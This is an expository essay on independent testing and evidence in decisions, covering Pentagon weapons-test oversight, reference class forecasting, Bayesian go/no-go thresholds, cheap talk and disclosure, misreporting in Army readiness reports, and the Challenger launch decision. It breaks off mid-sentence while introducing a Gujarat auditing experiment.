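The people who insisted on the parachute drop worked for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose Pentagon office oversees tests of new weapons by ordinary soldiers under realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after reports that the people buying weapons had a conflict of interest in overseeing the tests, and that new weapons had performed badly in service. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article from a group that campaigns for government oversight, gives the M16 rifle's deadly malfunctions in combat as an example.

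The armed services run the tests, but the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plans, analyses the results independently and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10 Armed Forces*, the director is independent of the officials who buy weapons.

Control over the test plan matters because small choices in it can decide the result. When the Army tested the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that soldiers carry, DOT&E made troops carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed pin and wiring assembly, which the Army redesigned. In the test of a new radar on the AWACS surveillance aircraft, DOT&E excluded people who had worked on the earlier engineering tests so that typical crews would operate the radar. It also had the contractor removed from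 data processing.

The M1A2 tank is the clearest case in which later tests resolved a disagreement between DOT&E and a military service. In its first operational test, in 1993, the tank fell short of its reliability standard and used 15% more fuel. The turret moved without a command, and the machine gun fired unintentionally. Army testers still considered the tank suitable for use, but DOT&E judged it unreliable and unsafe. The Army said more testing was unnecessary, but DOT&E secured it through a letter from the Secretary of Defense. In 1995, the turret again moved without a command. The tank passed in 1996 after more design changes.

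DOT&E disagreed with the service about the results for 5 of the 13 weapons that GAO examined, often because it read the same data less favourably. For example, hills sometimes blocked the radar on the Joint STARS surveillance aircraft. The Air Force wanted to record these cases as "nothing significant to report", but DOT&E objected that the crew had been unable to see anything.

DOT&E supplies evidence, though, and the decision-maker can still accept the risk and approve production after an unfavourable report. The Pentagon approved full production of the M1A2 after DOT&E had found it unsuitable. It also approved full production of Joint STARS after the system had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria and needed more tests on the other 53.

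A separate office provides an independent check only if it does its own work. According to the National Academies, GAO found in the 1980s that DOT&E had copied text verbatim from the services' documents, so those passages gave Congress no independent evidence. DOT&E officials accepted the criticism and blamed a staff shortage.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing office, saying that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026 (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

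Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. These are warnings from people whose own office had shrunk, not findings about a particular weapon. The staff also worried that the services could avoid tests by using a faster route for buying weapons. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

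The office still reports critical findings. In its report for fiscal 2025, released in March 2026, it told the Air Force to complete adequate testing of a fuze for its bunker-busting bomb, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Advises Completion Of Adequate Testing For Large Penetrator Smart Fuze*. But by August the Pentagon had put the annual reports, including old ones, behind a login that requires a Defense Department card. The official reason, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), is that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This is plausible, since the reports describe what doesn't work. But with the reports restricted, outsiders can no longer compare what a programme claims with what the testers saw.

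### Tests that are slow, costly or unrealistic

People who have to undergo tests often say they aren't worth the trouble. Denmark ended compulsory accreditation of its public hospitals in 2015 after critics complained that it took time away from patients, according to *Accreditation as a management tool*. The evidence on whether accreditation helps patients is mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviewed earlier research and found 15 studies that reported better outcomes for patients and 5 that found no such benefit. Well-run hospitals may both satisfy inspectors and keep patients alive, so the inspections may explain only part of the better outcomes.

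American weapons programmes make a similar complaint about DOT&E, and they have a point about its incentives. A programme manager has to balance performance, cost and schedule, while DOT&E is responsible only for testing performance, so it has little reason to consider the cost of a delay. GAO found that DOT&E consistently asked for more testing and the services for less. But GAO's 2015 review of the disputes found that few were significant and that they had added little cost or delay. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) presented this as proof that the critics were wrong. The finding is better evidence about typical programmes than about the few that a dispute did delay.

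No test can be completely realistic. Crews in tank tests aren't under enemy fire, and a simulated heart doesn't bleed like a real one. An unrealistic test can still be informative if the decision-maker knows whether it is easier or harder than the real task. When the test is easier, a failure is strong evidence and a pass is weak evidence. A team that can't repair a valve on a simulator is unlikely to manage it in a patient. When the test is harder, a pass is more informative than a failure.

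Suppose a half-day drill covers only part of the operation. It passes 95% of ready teams and also 60% of unready ones, because their weaknesses are in the parts it doesn't cover. If a team has a 50% chance of being ready, a pass raises that chance only to 61%, but a fail lowers it to 11%, because unready teams fail eight times as often as ready ones (40% against 5%). The drill is worth having if the director would cancel or wait after a fail. If he would go ahead anyway, because the date is fixed or the surgeon is too important to refuse, the drill won't affect his decision and will only let him cite a pass afterwards.

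A partial test loses its value when the team practises for the test instead of the task. If the surgeon knows that the drill always starts with the same alarm, she can train for that alarm, and unready teams will pass more than 60% of the time. Varying the drill takes little effort and protects against this.

Testing early also reduces delay, and a fault is cheaper to fix in a drawing than in a finished tank. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans a weapon and test in repeated rounds, partly on digital twins, which are computer models that engineers update to match the real system. Someone still has to check those models against the real system.

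The order of the tests matters too. Suppose that half of all teams fail a one-hour emergency drill, that a fifth fail a three-day simulator test, and that failing either would stop the project. Testing takes slightly more than three days on average if the simulator comes first, but about a day and a half if the drill comes first, because half the teams never reach the simulator.

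## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to act

After the tests, the medical director must decide whether to go ahead based on the surgeon's claim, the test results and several people's opinions. Bayes' rule can combine this evidence if he has a starting probability that the team is ready and a likelihood ratio for each item. He also needs a threshold, the probability of readiness above which he will go ahead.

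### Starting from similar cases

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They called forecasting from one's own plans and scenarios the inside view, and forecasting from how similar cases turned out the outside view.

Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) retells an example from Kahneman, who belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on, finished eight years later,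 and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

The expert knew about the other teams when he wrote down his first estimate, but he didn't use that knowledge. Kahneman, writing in McKinsey Quarterly, called the accuracy of the second forecast a fluke. He claimed only that well-chosen past cases indicate the right general range, which may be far from the plan's estimate.

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar finished projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Of 172 finished roads, about half had cost at least 15% more than planned and a fifth at least 32% more. Planners who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget on a road estimated at £100 million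 therefore had to ask for £132 million.

The first project to use these figures was a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Engineers who reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament applied the 57% addition for rail projects and got £400 million. The project needed £357 million for even a 50% chance of staying within budget.

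In 2020 a consultancy updated the figures in the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* and reviewed earlier studies. It concluded that reference classes give better forecasts than conventional methods, but only when the projects are large and similar and the class has enough of them. The consultancy holds Flyvbjerg's database, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Bert De Reyck and colleagues, who studied rail projects for the Department for Transport, preferred to use standard additions only in the early stages. They found that forecasts were quite accurate once planners had assessed a project's own risks.

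HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's current guide to appraising proposals, combines the two approaches. Officials first adjust their estimates by the average error in past forecasts. They then reduce the adjustment as they identify and prevent specific risks. A medical director can do much the same by starting from the record of other teams and revising his judgment based on evidence about this team.

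### Which cases are similar enough

The 2020 update shows how much the choice of class can matter. Six British bridges and tunnels had cost 60% more than planned on average, compared with 28% for 117 such projects worldwide. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, a bridge estimated at £100 million would need a budget of £207 million based on the British figures, or £162 million based on the worldwide ones. The consultants recommended the worldwide class because they considered fewer than 20 projects too small a sample. They found no statistically significant difference between the British projects and the others, but with only six British cases they could have missed a large difference.

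Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class is used. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability face some version of it. Devanesan (2023) argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that a decision-maker who treats the probability as a personal degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the case should count. Statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they can't settle a single case, as *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* acknowledges.

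Suppose the director finds 20 teams that began robotic valve repair, and their later results show that 10 had been ready. That gives his own team a starting chance of 50%. But seven of the ten teams whose surgeon had long experience of open valve repair were ready, compared with only three of the ten that had never used a robot. His team belongs to both groups. He can't prove which class is the right one, so he should work through the decision with 30%, 50% and 70% and see whether the answer changes. He should also choose his classes before he sees the test results, or he may favour the class that supports what he already wants to do. The 50% figure is itself uncertain because it comes from only 20 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%.

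He also needs to know how the teams got onto his list. If all 20 had said they were ready, the 50% already reflects that claim, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of this surgeon's "yes" would count it twice.

Past cases are least helpful when something is entirely new. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that the outside view may fail to predict extreme outcomes that have no precedent. But Flyvbjerg points out that most projects are new only to the people doing them. A hospital about to perform the country's first robotic valve repair can still look at how teams fared when they first used robots for other operations.

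### From a starting chance to a decision

The director starts with a 50% chance that the team is ready, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose that 95% of ready teams call themselves ready, and so do 70% of unready ones. The surgeon says her team is ready, so the director multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, which raises the chance only to 58%. If she had said "not ready", he would have multiplied the odds by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth, and the chance would have fallen to 14%.

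Her team then passes a simulator test that 90% of ready teams and 20% of unready ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so the chance that her team is ready rises to 86%.

Whether 86% is enough depends on the harm each error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the team is ready, *H* the harm of a premature go-ahead and *D* the harm of a needless delay. If the director goes ahead, he is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. If he waits, he is wrong with probability *p*, and the expected harm is *p* × *D*. Going ahead is better when

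(1 − *p*) × *H* < *p* × *D*, which means *p* > *H* / (*H* + *D*)

If a premature go-ahead does ten times as much harm as a needless delay, the threshold for going ahead is a 10/11 probability of readiness, or about 91% (odds of 10 to 1). Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the same kind of threshold for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

To see where the ratio of ten could come from, suppose that 2% of patients die with conventional surgery or a ready robotic team, and 10% die with an unready robotic team. Going ahead too early then causes eight extra deaths per hundred patients, while a needless delay denies patients a faster recovery. If the director, after talking to patients, thinks that a faster recovery for a hundred people is worth as much as preventing 0.8 of a death, the ratio is ten. Other people could weigh these harms differently,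 which would change the threshold.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn in *The threshold model revisited* that the formula requires the probability and the harms to be independent of each other. If the director defined a "ready" team as one whose patient survives, he would count the risk of death twice, because it would both lower *p* and raise *H*. He avoids this by defining readiness as the ability to meet the standards on the list.

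At 86%, he should not go ahead yet. He asks for a second test, and the team passes again:

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the team is ready | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar teams | – | 50% | Wait |
| The surgeon says "ready" | 1.36 | 58% | Wait |
| First pass | 4.5 | 86% | Wait |
| Second pass, fully independent | 4.5 | 96.5% | Go ahead |
| *Or* second pass, with a 50% chance that it only repeats the first | 1.58 | 90.6% | Wait |

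The last two rows describe the same report of a second pass. The decision changes if there is more than about a 47% chance that the second examiner repeated the first result without looking for himself.

### Which inputs matter

HM Treasury asks officials to calculate switching values, the values at which a change in one input would reverse a decision. The director can do something similar by changing one input at a time:

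| Change | After one pass | After a second, independent pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 96.5% |
| Starting chance of 30% | 72% | 92% |
| Starting chance of 70% | 93% | 98% |
| 95% of unready teams say "ready", so the claim is worthless | 82% | 95% |
| Only 50% of unready teams say "ready" | 90% | 97% |
| 80% of ready teams pass the test, not 90% | 84% | 96% |
| 10% of unready teams pass the test, not 20% | 92% | 99% |
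| 40% of unready teams pass the test | 75% | 87% |

The surgeon's "yes" has so little effect that ignoring it would change neither decision. The share of unready teams that pass the test matters most. If it is 10%, one pass is enough to go ahead, but if it is 40%, even two passes are not. Someone with a day to improve these figures would do best to estimate that share, perhaps by giving the test to a team known to be unready.

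All these calculations multiply the likelihood ratios together, which assumes conditional independence. Among ready teams, passing one test must not make passing the other more likely, and the same must hold among unready teams. This assumption can fail even when the two examiners are honest and never speak to each other.

Suppose that one unready team in five has a fault that the simulator can't reveal, such as not knowing how to control heavy bleeding. These teams pass as often as ready ones, 90% of the time. The other unready teams pass only 2.5% of the time, so the overall pass rate for unready teams is still 20%. But an unready team that has passed once very probably has the hidden fault, so it will probably pass again. The chance that an unready team passes twice is about 16%, not 4%. The second pass therefore multiplies the odds of readiness by only 1.1, which raises the chance of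 readiness to 87% instead of 96.5%. The director would do better to replace the second simulator test with a drill on bleeding.

### Why admissions count for more

In the example, "not ready" divides the odds by six, while "ready" multiplies them by only 1.36. Economists explain this with the theory of cheap talk, which is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will reveal only the range in which the truth lies.

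We can apply a standard example of their model to the surgeon. She knows how ready her team is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the director considers every value equally likely. He wants to give her cases whose difficulty matches the team's readiness, but she wants cases 10 points harder. If he believed any number she gave, she would add 10. He would learn to subtract 10, and she would then add more, so exact numbers would soon become useless.

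The surgeon can still be honest if she chooses between two vaguer statements, "we are below 30" and "we are above 30". The director responds with cases at the middle of the stated range, which is difficulty 15 or 65. If the team is at exactly 30, the surgeon would like cases of difficulty 40, which is 25 points from both, so she has no preference between the statements. She prefers the easier cases if the team is weaker than that and the harder cases if it is stronger, so she tells the truth either way.

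The admission is more precise because "below 30" leaves a range of 30 points, while "above 30" leaves 70. Crawford and Sobel also found that talk becomes, in one sense, more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. If the surgeon wanted cases only 5 points harder, she could credibly distinguish three ranges, but if she wanted them 25 points harder, nothing she said would be informative.

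An admission deserves this extra weight only if it goes against the speaker's interest. A team may call itself unready to get money for training or to avoid an unpleasant task. If 20% of ready teams and 30% of unready ones say "not ready" for such reasons, that answer lowers a 50% chance that the team is ready only to 40%.

The director can also attach a penalty to a false "yes". In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003), Navin Kartik studied speakers who can talk freely but can also send messages that carry a penalty if false. The director could require the surgeon to sign a statement that her whole team has completed the emergency drill, putting her licence at risk if it is false. If that requirement cut the share of unready teams that say "ready" from 70% to 40%, a "yes" would raise the director's estimate that the team is ready from 50% to 70%, instead of to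 58%.

### What silence means

A simulator recording is different from cheap talk because the director can check it. The surgeon can withhold it but can't easily fake it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed evidence of this kind in 1981.

Suppose every team has a certified score from 1 to 10, and all scores are equally common. If no team showed its score, the director would assume each had the average, 5.5, so a team with a 10 would show its score. The average of the remaining teams would then fall to 5, which gives a team with a 9 a reason to show its score too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score until only teams with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing theirs. A sceptical director can therefore assume that any team that doesn't show its score has a 1.

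This argument holds only if the claimant has the evidence, the director knows that she has it, and she can show it with little effort or expense. She must also want him to think well of the team, and he must notice when something is missing. In Milgrom (2008), *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, a furnace salesman shows a customer a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. A customer who never wonders about the other charts will learn only what the salesman wants him to know.

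Often the director doesn't know whether the evidence exists. Suppose half of all teams have taken the simulator test, and only those that passed mention it. A ready team then stays silent with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and an unready one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 and lowers the chance that the team is ready from 58% to 45%. If the director learns from the entry log that the team took the test, silence means that it failed, so the chance drops to about 15% and the odds against the team become nearly five times as high as they were before the director checked the log.

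Silence is also weak evidence that people are unready when they have another reason for it. The planners of the Iran hostage rescue could not show their rehearsals to outsiders without risking a leak. A hospital's lawyers may forbid staff to release any recordings of patients, whatever they show. The director should ask why the evidence is being withheld, then check whether the same people release similar evidence when it is favourable.

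Requiring advisers to reveal what they stand to gain can backfire, as Onuchic (2022) shows in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*. In her model, a seller gives buyers information partly to steer them towards more profitable products. If buyers can see which products are profitable, the seller can no longer steer them this way and may stop providing the information. The result is theoretical, and a hospital still has good reasons to ask a salesman about his commission on a robot. But it should expect him to volunteer less information afterwards, and should also ask for the test data.

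### The value of one more check

A further check is worth having only if some result would change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, used this idea to derive two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and consider a test only if it is between them.

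For the simulator test, the lower threshold is about 69%, because below that even a pass would leave the odds under 10 to 1. The upper threshold is about 99%, because above that the director would go ahead even after a fail. These figures assume the test costs nothing, and any cost narrows the range.

At an 86% chance that the team is ready, a second test could change the director's decision. Suppose a needless delay causes 1 unit of harm and a premature go-ahead causes 10. If he waits, the expected harm is 0.86. If he orders an independent second test and follows the result, he will sometimes approve an unready team (0.14 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.28) and sometimes hold back a ready one (0.86 × 0.1 = 0.09), for a total of 0.37. The test therefore reduces expected harm by 0.49, about half the harm of a needless delay. If that delay would last six months, a two-week test is clearly worthwhile.

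The half-dependent second test is worth nothing by this measure. A pass would raise the probability to just below the director's threshold and a fail would leave it far below, so he would wait either way.

The two thresholds can mislead someone who plans only one step ahead. After the surgeon's claim, the chance was 58%, which was below the lower threshold, so the first test alone could not have justified going ahead. It was still worth doing because a second test could follow.

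A deadline can lower the confidence needed to act. Suppose the hospital will lose the robot if the programme doesn't start this month, which doubles the harm of a needless delay. Starting with an unready team is now five times as harmful as a needless delay, rather than ten, so the threshold falls from 91% to 83%. The director, who is 86% confident that the team is ready, should therefore go ahead without a second test. The team is no more ready than before, so he should tell patients that he is accepting a larger risk to them because of the deadline. He should also check that the deadline is real, since the manufacturer may be willing to wait.

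He can sometimes lower the threshold in a better way, by making a premature go-ahead less harmful. If a licensed proctor who can take over attends the first operations, a premature go-ahead might do only four times as much harm as a needless delay, which would put the threshold at 80%. HM Treasury recommends looking for this kind of flexibility in projects that are uncertain or hard to reverse, so that people can change course as they learn more.

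### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof falls on whoever would lose the argument without further evidence. With a threshold of 91% and a starting chance of 50%, the surgeon bears that burden. If a patient will die without the robotic operation and has no alternative, needless delay may be ten times as bad as going ahead wrongly. The threshold is then about 9%, and anyone who wants to stop the operation has to produce the evidence.

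Reference class forecasting also requires evidence from people who say their project is better than the rest. Flyvbjerg would let managers add less to their budgets only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did. In Edinburgh, the reviewers found no such evidence and called the case for a smaller addition weak. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) states the general rule that an unbiased inside estimate should either match the outside view or come with robust and clear evidence for the difference.

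Making the claimant supply the evidence is practical because she can usually get it more easily than anyone else, and she has a reason to hand it over if her claim fails without it. But pressure to go ahead can quietly reverse the burden of proof, as it did before the Challenger launch, when engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

A strict threshold already allows for the harm of going ahead too early, so a director who also chooses a low starting chance "to be safe" counts that harm against the surgeon twice. If he cuts the starting chance from 50% to 20%, a ready team that passes two independent tests will reach only 87%, and he will hold it back for no good reason.

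### The case against the numbers

Many people would object that the director has invented most of these inputs. Nobody knows whether 70% of unready teams say "ready", or whether one error is exactly ten times as bad as the other. Multiplying these guesses produces a figure such as 90.6%, which looks like a measurement, and the director then waits because it is 0.3 points below a threshold that is also a guess.

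Practitioners share some of these worries. HM Treasury warns that estimating the probabilities of different scenarios can introduce "spurious accuracy". Its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that officials still relied too much on benefit-cost ratios, and under the new guide they may not reject a proposal just because its ratio falls below a fixed value. In TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017), the actuaries' professional body complains that large standard additions to budgets can distort comparisons between projects. Doctors have had the threshold model since the 1970s but seldom use it. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that its thresholds have often seemed implausibly far from those at which doctors act.

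The usual reply is that a director who goes ahead without numbers because he "feels comfortable" has still judged how likely the team is to be ready and how bad a mistake would be, but nobody can see or challenge those judgements. Pauker and Kassirer presented their method partly as a way to examine the effect of "soft" clinical information. Written figures also help people find out what they disagree about. If the surgeon and the director both put the chance that the team is ready at 86% but only the surgeon wants to go ahead, another test may not settle the matter, because they disagree about the harm of waiting.

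This answers the objection that the numbers are invented well, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that they are falsely precise. Nobody should treat 90.6% and 91% as different. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the decision depends on whether the second examiner's judgment was independent, and the director can ask him what he saw.

Records can gradually replace the guesses. The *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) explains that the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the British government's official economic forecasts, must by law assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. A hospital could keep the same kind of record for its claims and tests, but it would learn slowly. If 8 of the first 40 unready teams passed the simulator test, the true pass rate for unready teams could still be anywhere from about 9% to 36%, and the chance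 that a team is ready after one pass could be anywhere from 77% to 93%.

Until the records are better, the director can work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change his decision. With the other figures unchanged, he should go ahead after two independent passes unless more than about a third of unready teams pass the test. A mentor who has watched dozens of teams may not know whether the true figure is 15% or 25%, but she probably knows whether it is above a third.

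## How pressure distorts the claims and the checks

The medical director assumed that 70% of unready teams would call themselves ready, without asking why. Some of those teams are honestly mistaken, as research on self-assessment would predict, while others know about a weakness and don't mention it. The difference doesn't affect the Bayes' rule calculation, but it matters if the director wants better answers next year. Feedback and training can reduce honest error but do little about misreporting, which means saying something one doesn't believe or leaving out something one knows to matter. People misreport less when they have less to lose by telling the truth.

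Misreporting often leaves traces. People may be gloomier in private than in the official report. Results may cluster just inside a limit, where honest mistakes would have fallen on both sides. Most tellingly, the same person may report differently when someone else starts paying. People can misreport without planning to deceive anyone, and many of those involved think of themselves as honest.

### Requirements nobody can meet

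A 2002 study at the US Army War College found that higher headquarters required 297 days of training a year from a company, but company commanders had only 256 days available. Even a company that wasted no time could have done only about 86% of the required training. Ten years later the Army's inspector general looked at companies in 16 locations as they went through the cycle that prepares units to deploy. The companies could not complete all their mandatory tasks at any of the locations.

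Commanders could seldom report that they had left something out. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015), both retired officers who work at the War College, examined what commanders reported instead. They held discussions with scores of officers and a few civilians, including captains at two bases, majors at a third, Pentagon staff, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Officers typically began by denying that they had ever sent a false report. After about twenty minutes they started to talk of "fudging" and "checking the box", and then gave examples.

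One captain said a squad of nine would have its smartest member take an online course nine times so that everybody got a certificate. Another walked in on his platoon sergeant printing certificates with soldiers' names on them. A company in a war zone gave its quarterly training on sexual assault by telling the platoons over the radio not to touch girls. A third captain reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, though he knew they would all break down if ordered to move. Such figures feed into a unit's readiness rating.

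Officers kept their figures high for fear of standing out. One officer said that a commander who truthfully reported 85% would look like the only one in the Army who had failed, because all the others had reported 100%. The Army was shrinking at the time, and few officers wanted to give it a reason to let them go.

Officers who lied told themselves they were protecting their soldiers or resisting a foolish demand. Some of the lies were serious. One captain altered a report on two lieutenants who might have had brain injuries, changing how far one of them had stood from the explosion. An accurate report would have meant evacuating him and, the captain believed, leaving the platoon without a leader at a dangerous moment. Wong and Gerras call the underlying process ethical fading, in which someone who has signed hundreds of forms that nobody seems to read stops thinking of a signature as a promise.

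Officers said they reported accurately when they could see the purpose of a report, such as a request to evacuate casualties. But they disagreed about which reports mattered. Some thought it acceptable to keep quiet about a weapon fired by accident, while others considered that a serious breach of discipline. A reader can't know which incidents each sender thought acceptable to leave out.

The study is good evidence of how false reports come about, but not of how common they are. Wong and Gerras did not choose officers at random, count how many admitted to what, or compare any report with records. Interviewees who made admissions after twenty minutes of denial may have become more frank, or may have learned what the interviewers wanted to hear. One reason to believe the admissions is that in 1970, War College researchers found that officers of every rank they sampled, from first lieutenant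 to brigadier general, described inaccurate reporting as rampant.

### What is lost on the way up

A colonel told Wong and Gerras that his brigade commander had to send in a weekly report on Friday. The battalions therefore finished theirs on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday, and everyone involved knew that the companies were describing events that had not happened yet. Staff officers in the Pentagon said they didn't trust the figures they received, and one added that he used to send in inaccurate figures himself.

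American commanders in the wars of that period also rated the readiness of the local forces they worked with. Another colonel described how a newly arrived commander would give low ratings and then raise them before going home. Each commander could show progress, but anyone reading several years of these reports would have seen one improvement after another in a force that might not have changed.

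Small omissions add up even when nobody hides much. Suppose news of a serious problem has to pass through four levels, and people at each level pass it on 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, they might decide that the problem is nearly fixed or not worth the boss's time. The news then has a 41% chance of reaching the top (0.8 to the power of 4). Leaders would hear nothing about 59% of such problems, so their hearing nothing multiplies the odds that all is well by only 1.7 (1 divided by 0.59).

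### The Challenger launch

NASA's readiness reviews for the space shuttle had four levels. Contractors certified their own parts in writing, project managers at NASA's centres reviewed the certificates, and two higher levels approved the result. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reported in 1986 that NASA had followed this procedure for Challenger's last flight, but the most important problem did not reach the top level.

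The problem was the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Since 1982 NASA had listed them as a part that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. In 1985, after hot gas damaged even the second of the two seals in one joint, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it six times in a row. The officials at the two top levels did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The certificate that the contractor, Morton Thiokol, signed on 9 January 1986 did not mention the seals, nor did the rest of the review, which ran to several inches of paper.

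On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would move too slowly to close the joint. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. More soot had passed the seals on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), than on any other. In a teleconference that evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

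George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by this advice, though he added that he would not launch against it. Mulloy argued that the data didn't support it. They had a point. Soot had also got past the seals on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not put a number on his worry when asked. Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. According to Boisjoly, he and a colleague went on objecting and no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the advice. Challenger took off the next morning at 36°F and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

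Explaining his change of mind to the Rogers Commission, Lund said that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody had launched in such cold before, so nobody could prove that launching was safe or unsafe. If Thiokol had been required to prove it was ready, as usual, the same lack of data would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

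Lund said he noticed the reversal only days later. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him, and both men remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Their accounts don't rule out pressure, since people can give way to it without noticing. A decision-maker can guard against this by stating at the start of a meeting what will happen if neither side proves its case.

The warning also became weaker as people passed it on. In an earlier call that afternoon, one NASA manager had understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, while another, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions. Reinartz decided not to tell the level above him, and the officials who gave final approval never learned that Thiokol had first advised against the launch.

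### How damage came to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first attributed the Challenger accident to ordinary misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she says the commission's report seemed to describe managers who knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she calls this explanation the "amoral calculator" model, which assumes that people weigh what they could gain and lose, and do wrong when the gain is greater.

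She changed her mind after consulting NASA's archives. She examined the three most controversial decisions and found that the apparent violations complied with NASA's own rules. For example, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says that members of the commission mistook waivers, which were a formal procedure, for a reckless setting aside of requirements.

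Vaughan's alternative, set out in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, is the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage to the seals, analysed it and concluded that the joint had enough margin, so the shuttle flew again. The next time they saw similar damage, it was within their experience. By 1985 they were accepting damage that would have alarmed them in 1981, though no single step had seemed large.

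The shuttle's 24 earlier flights without losing a crew made this reasoning persuasive, but they were weak evidence. By the calculation used earlier for missiles, 24 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, and none of those launches had been as cold as Challenger's.

Vaughan's account explains well why the certificates didn't mention the damage. People who no longer regarded it as a problem had nothing to report, and the commission found that managers at Thiokol and in the booster project did not consider it critical. Her account fits the last evening less easily, because the engineers did see a danger and said so. Vaughan answers that everyone was still following NASA's standards for technical argument, which required numbers that Boisjoly didn't have. That is compatible with pressure, since a manager who wants to launch can follow the rules and still ask for more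 proof than anyone could produce by morning.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Threatening punishment may deter a calculating manager, but it won't affect one who believes he is following the rules. A limit agreed in advance, such as no launch below 53°F without new tests, would work in both cases. Vaughan's new preface describes a similar decision process before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, by which time most of the people had changed.

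### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

The best experiment on misreporting comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its most polluting factories have had to send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Auditors could work at the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could be disqualified for filing false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but measuring everything properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

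Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

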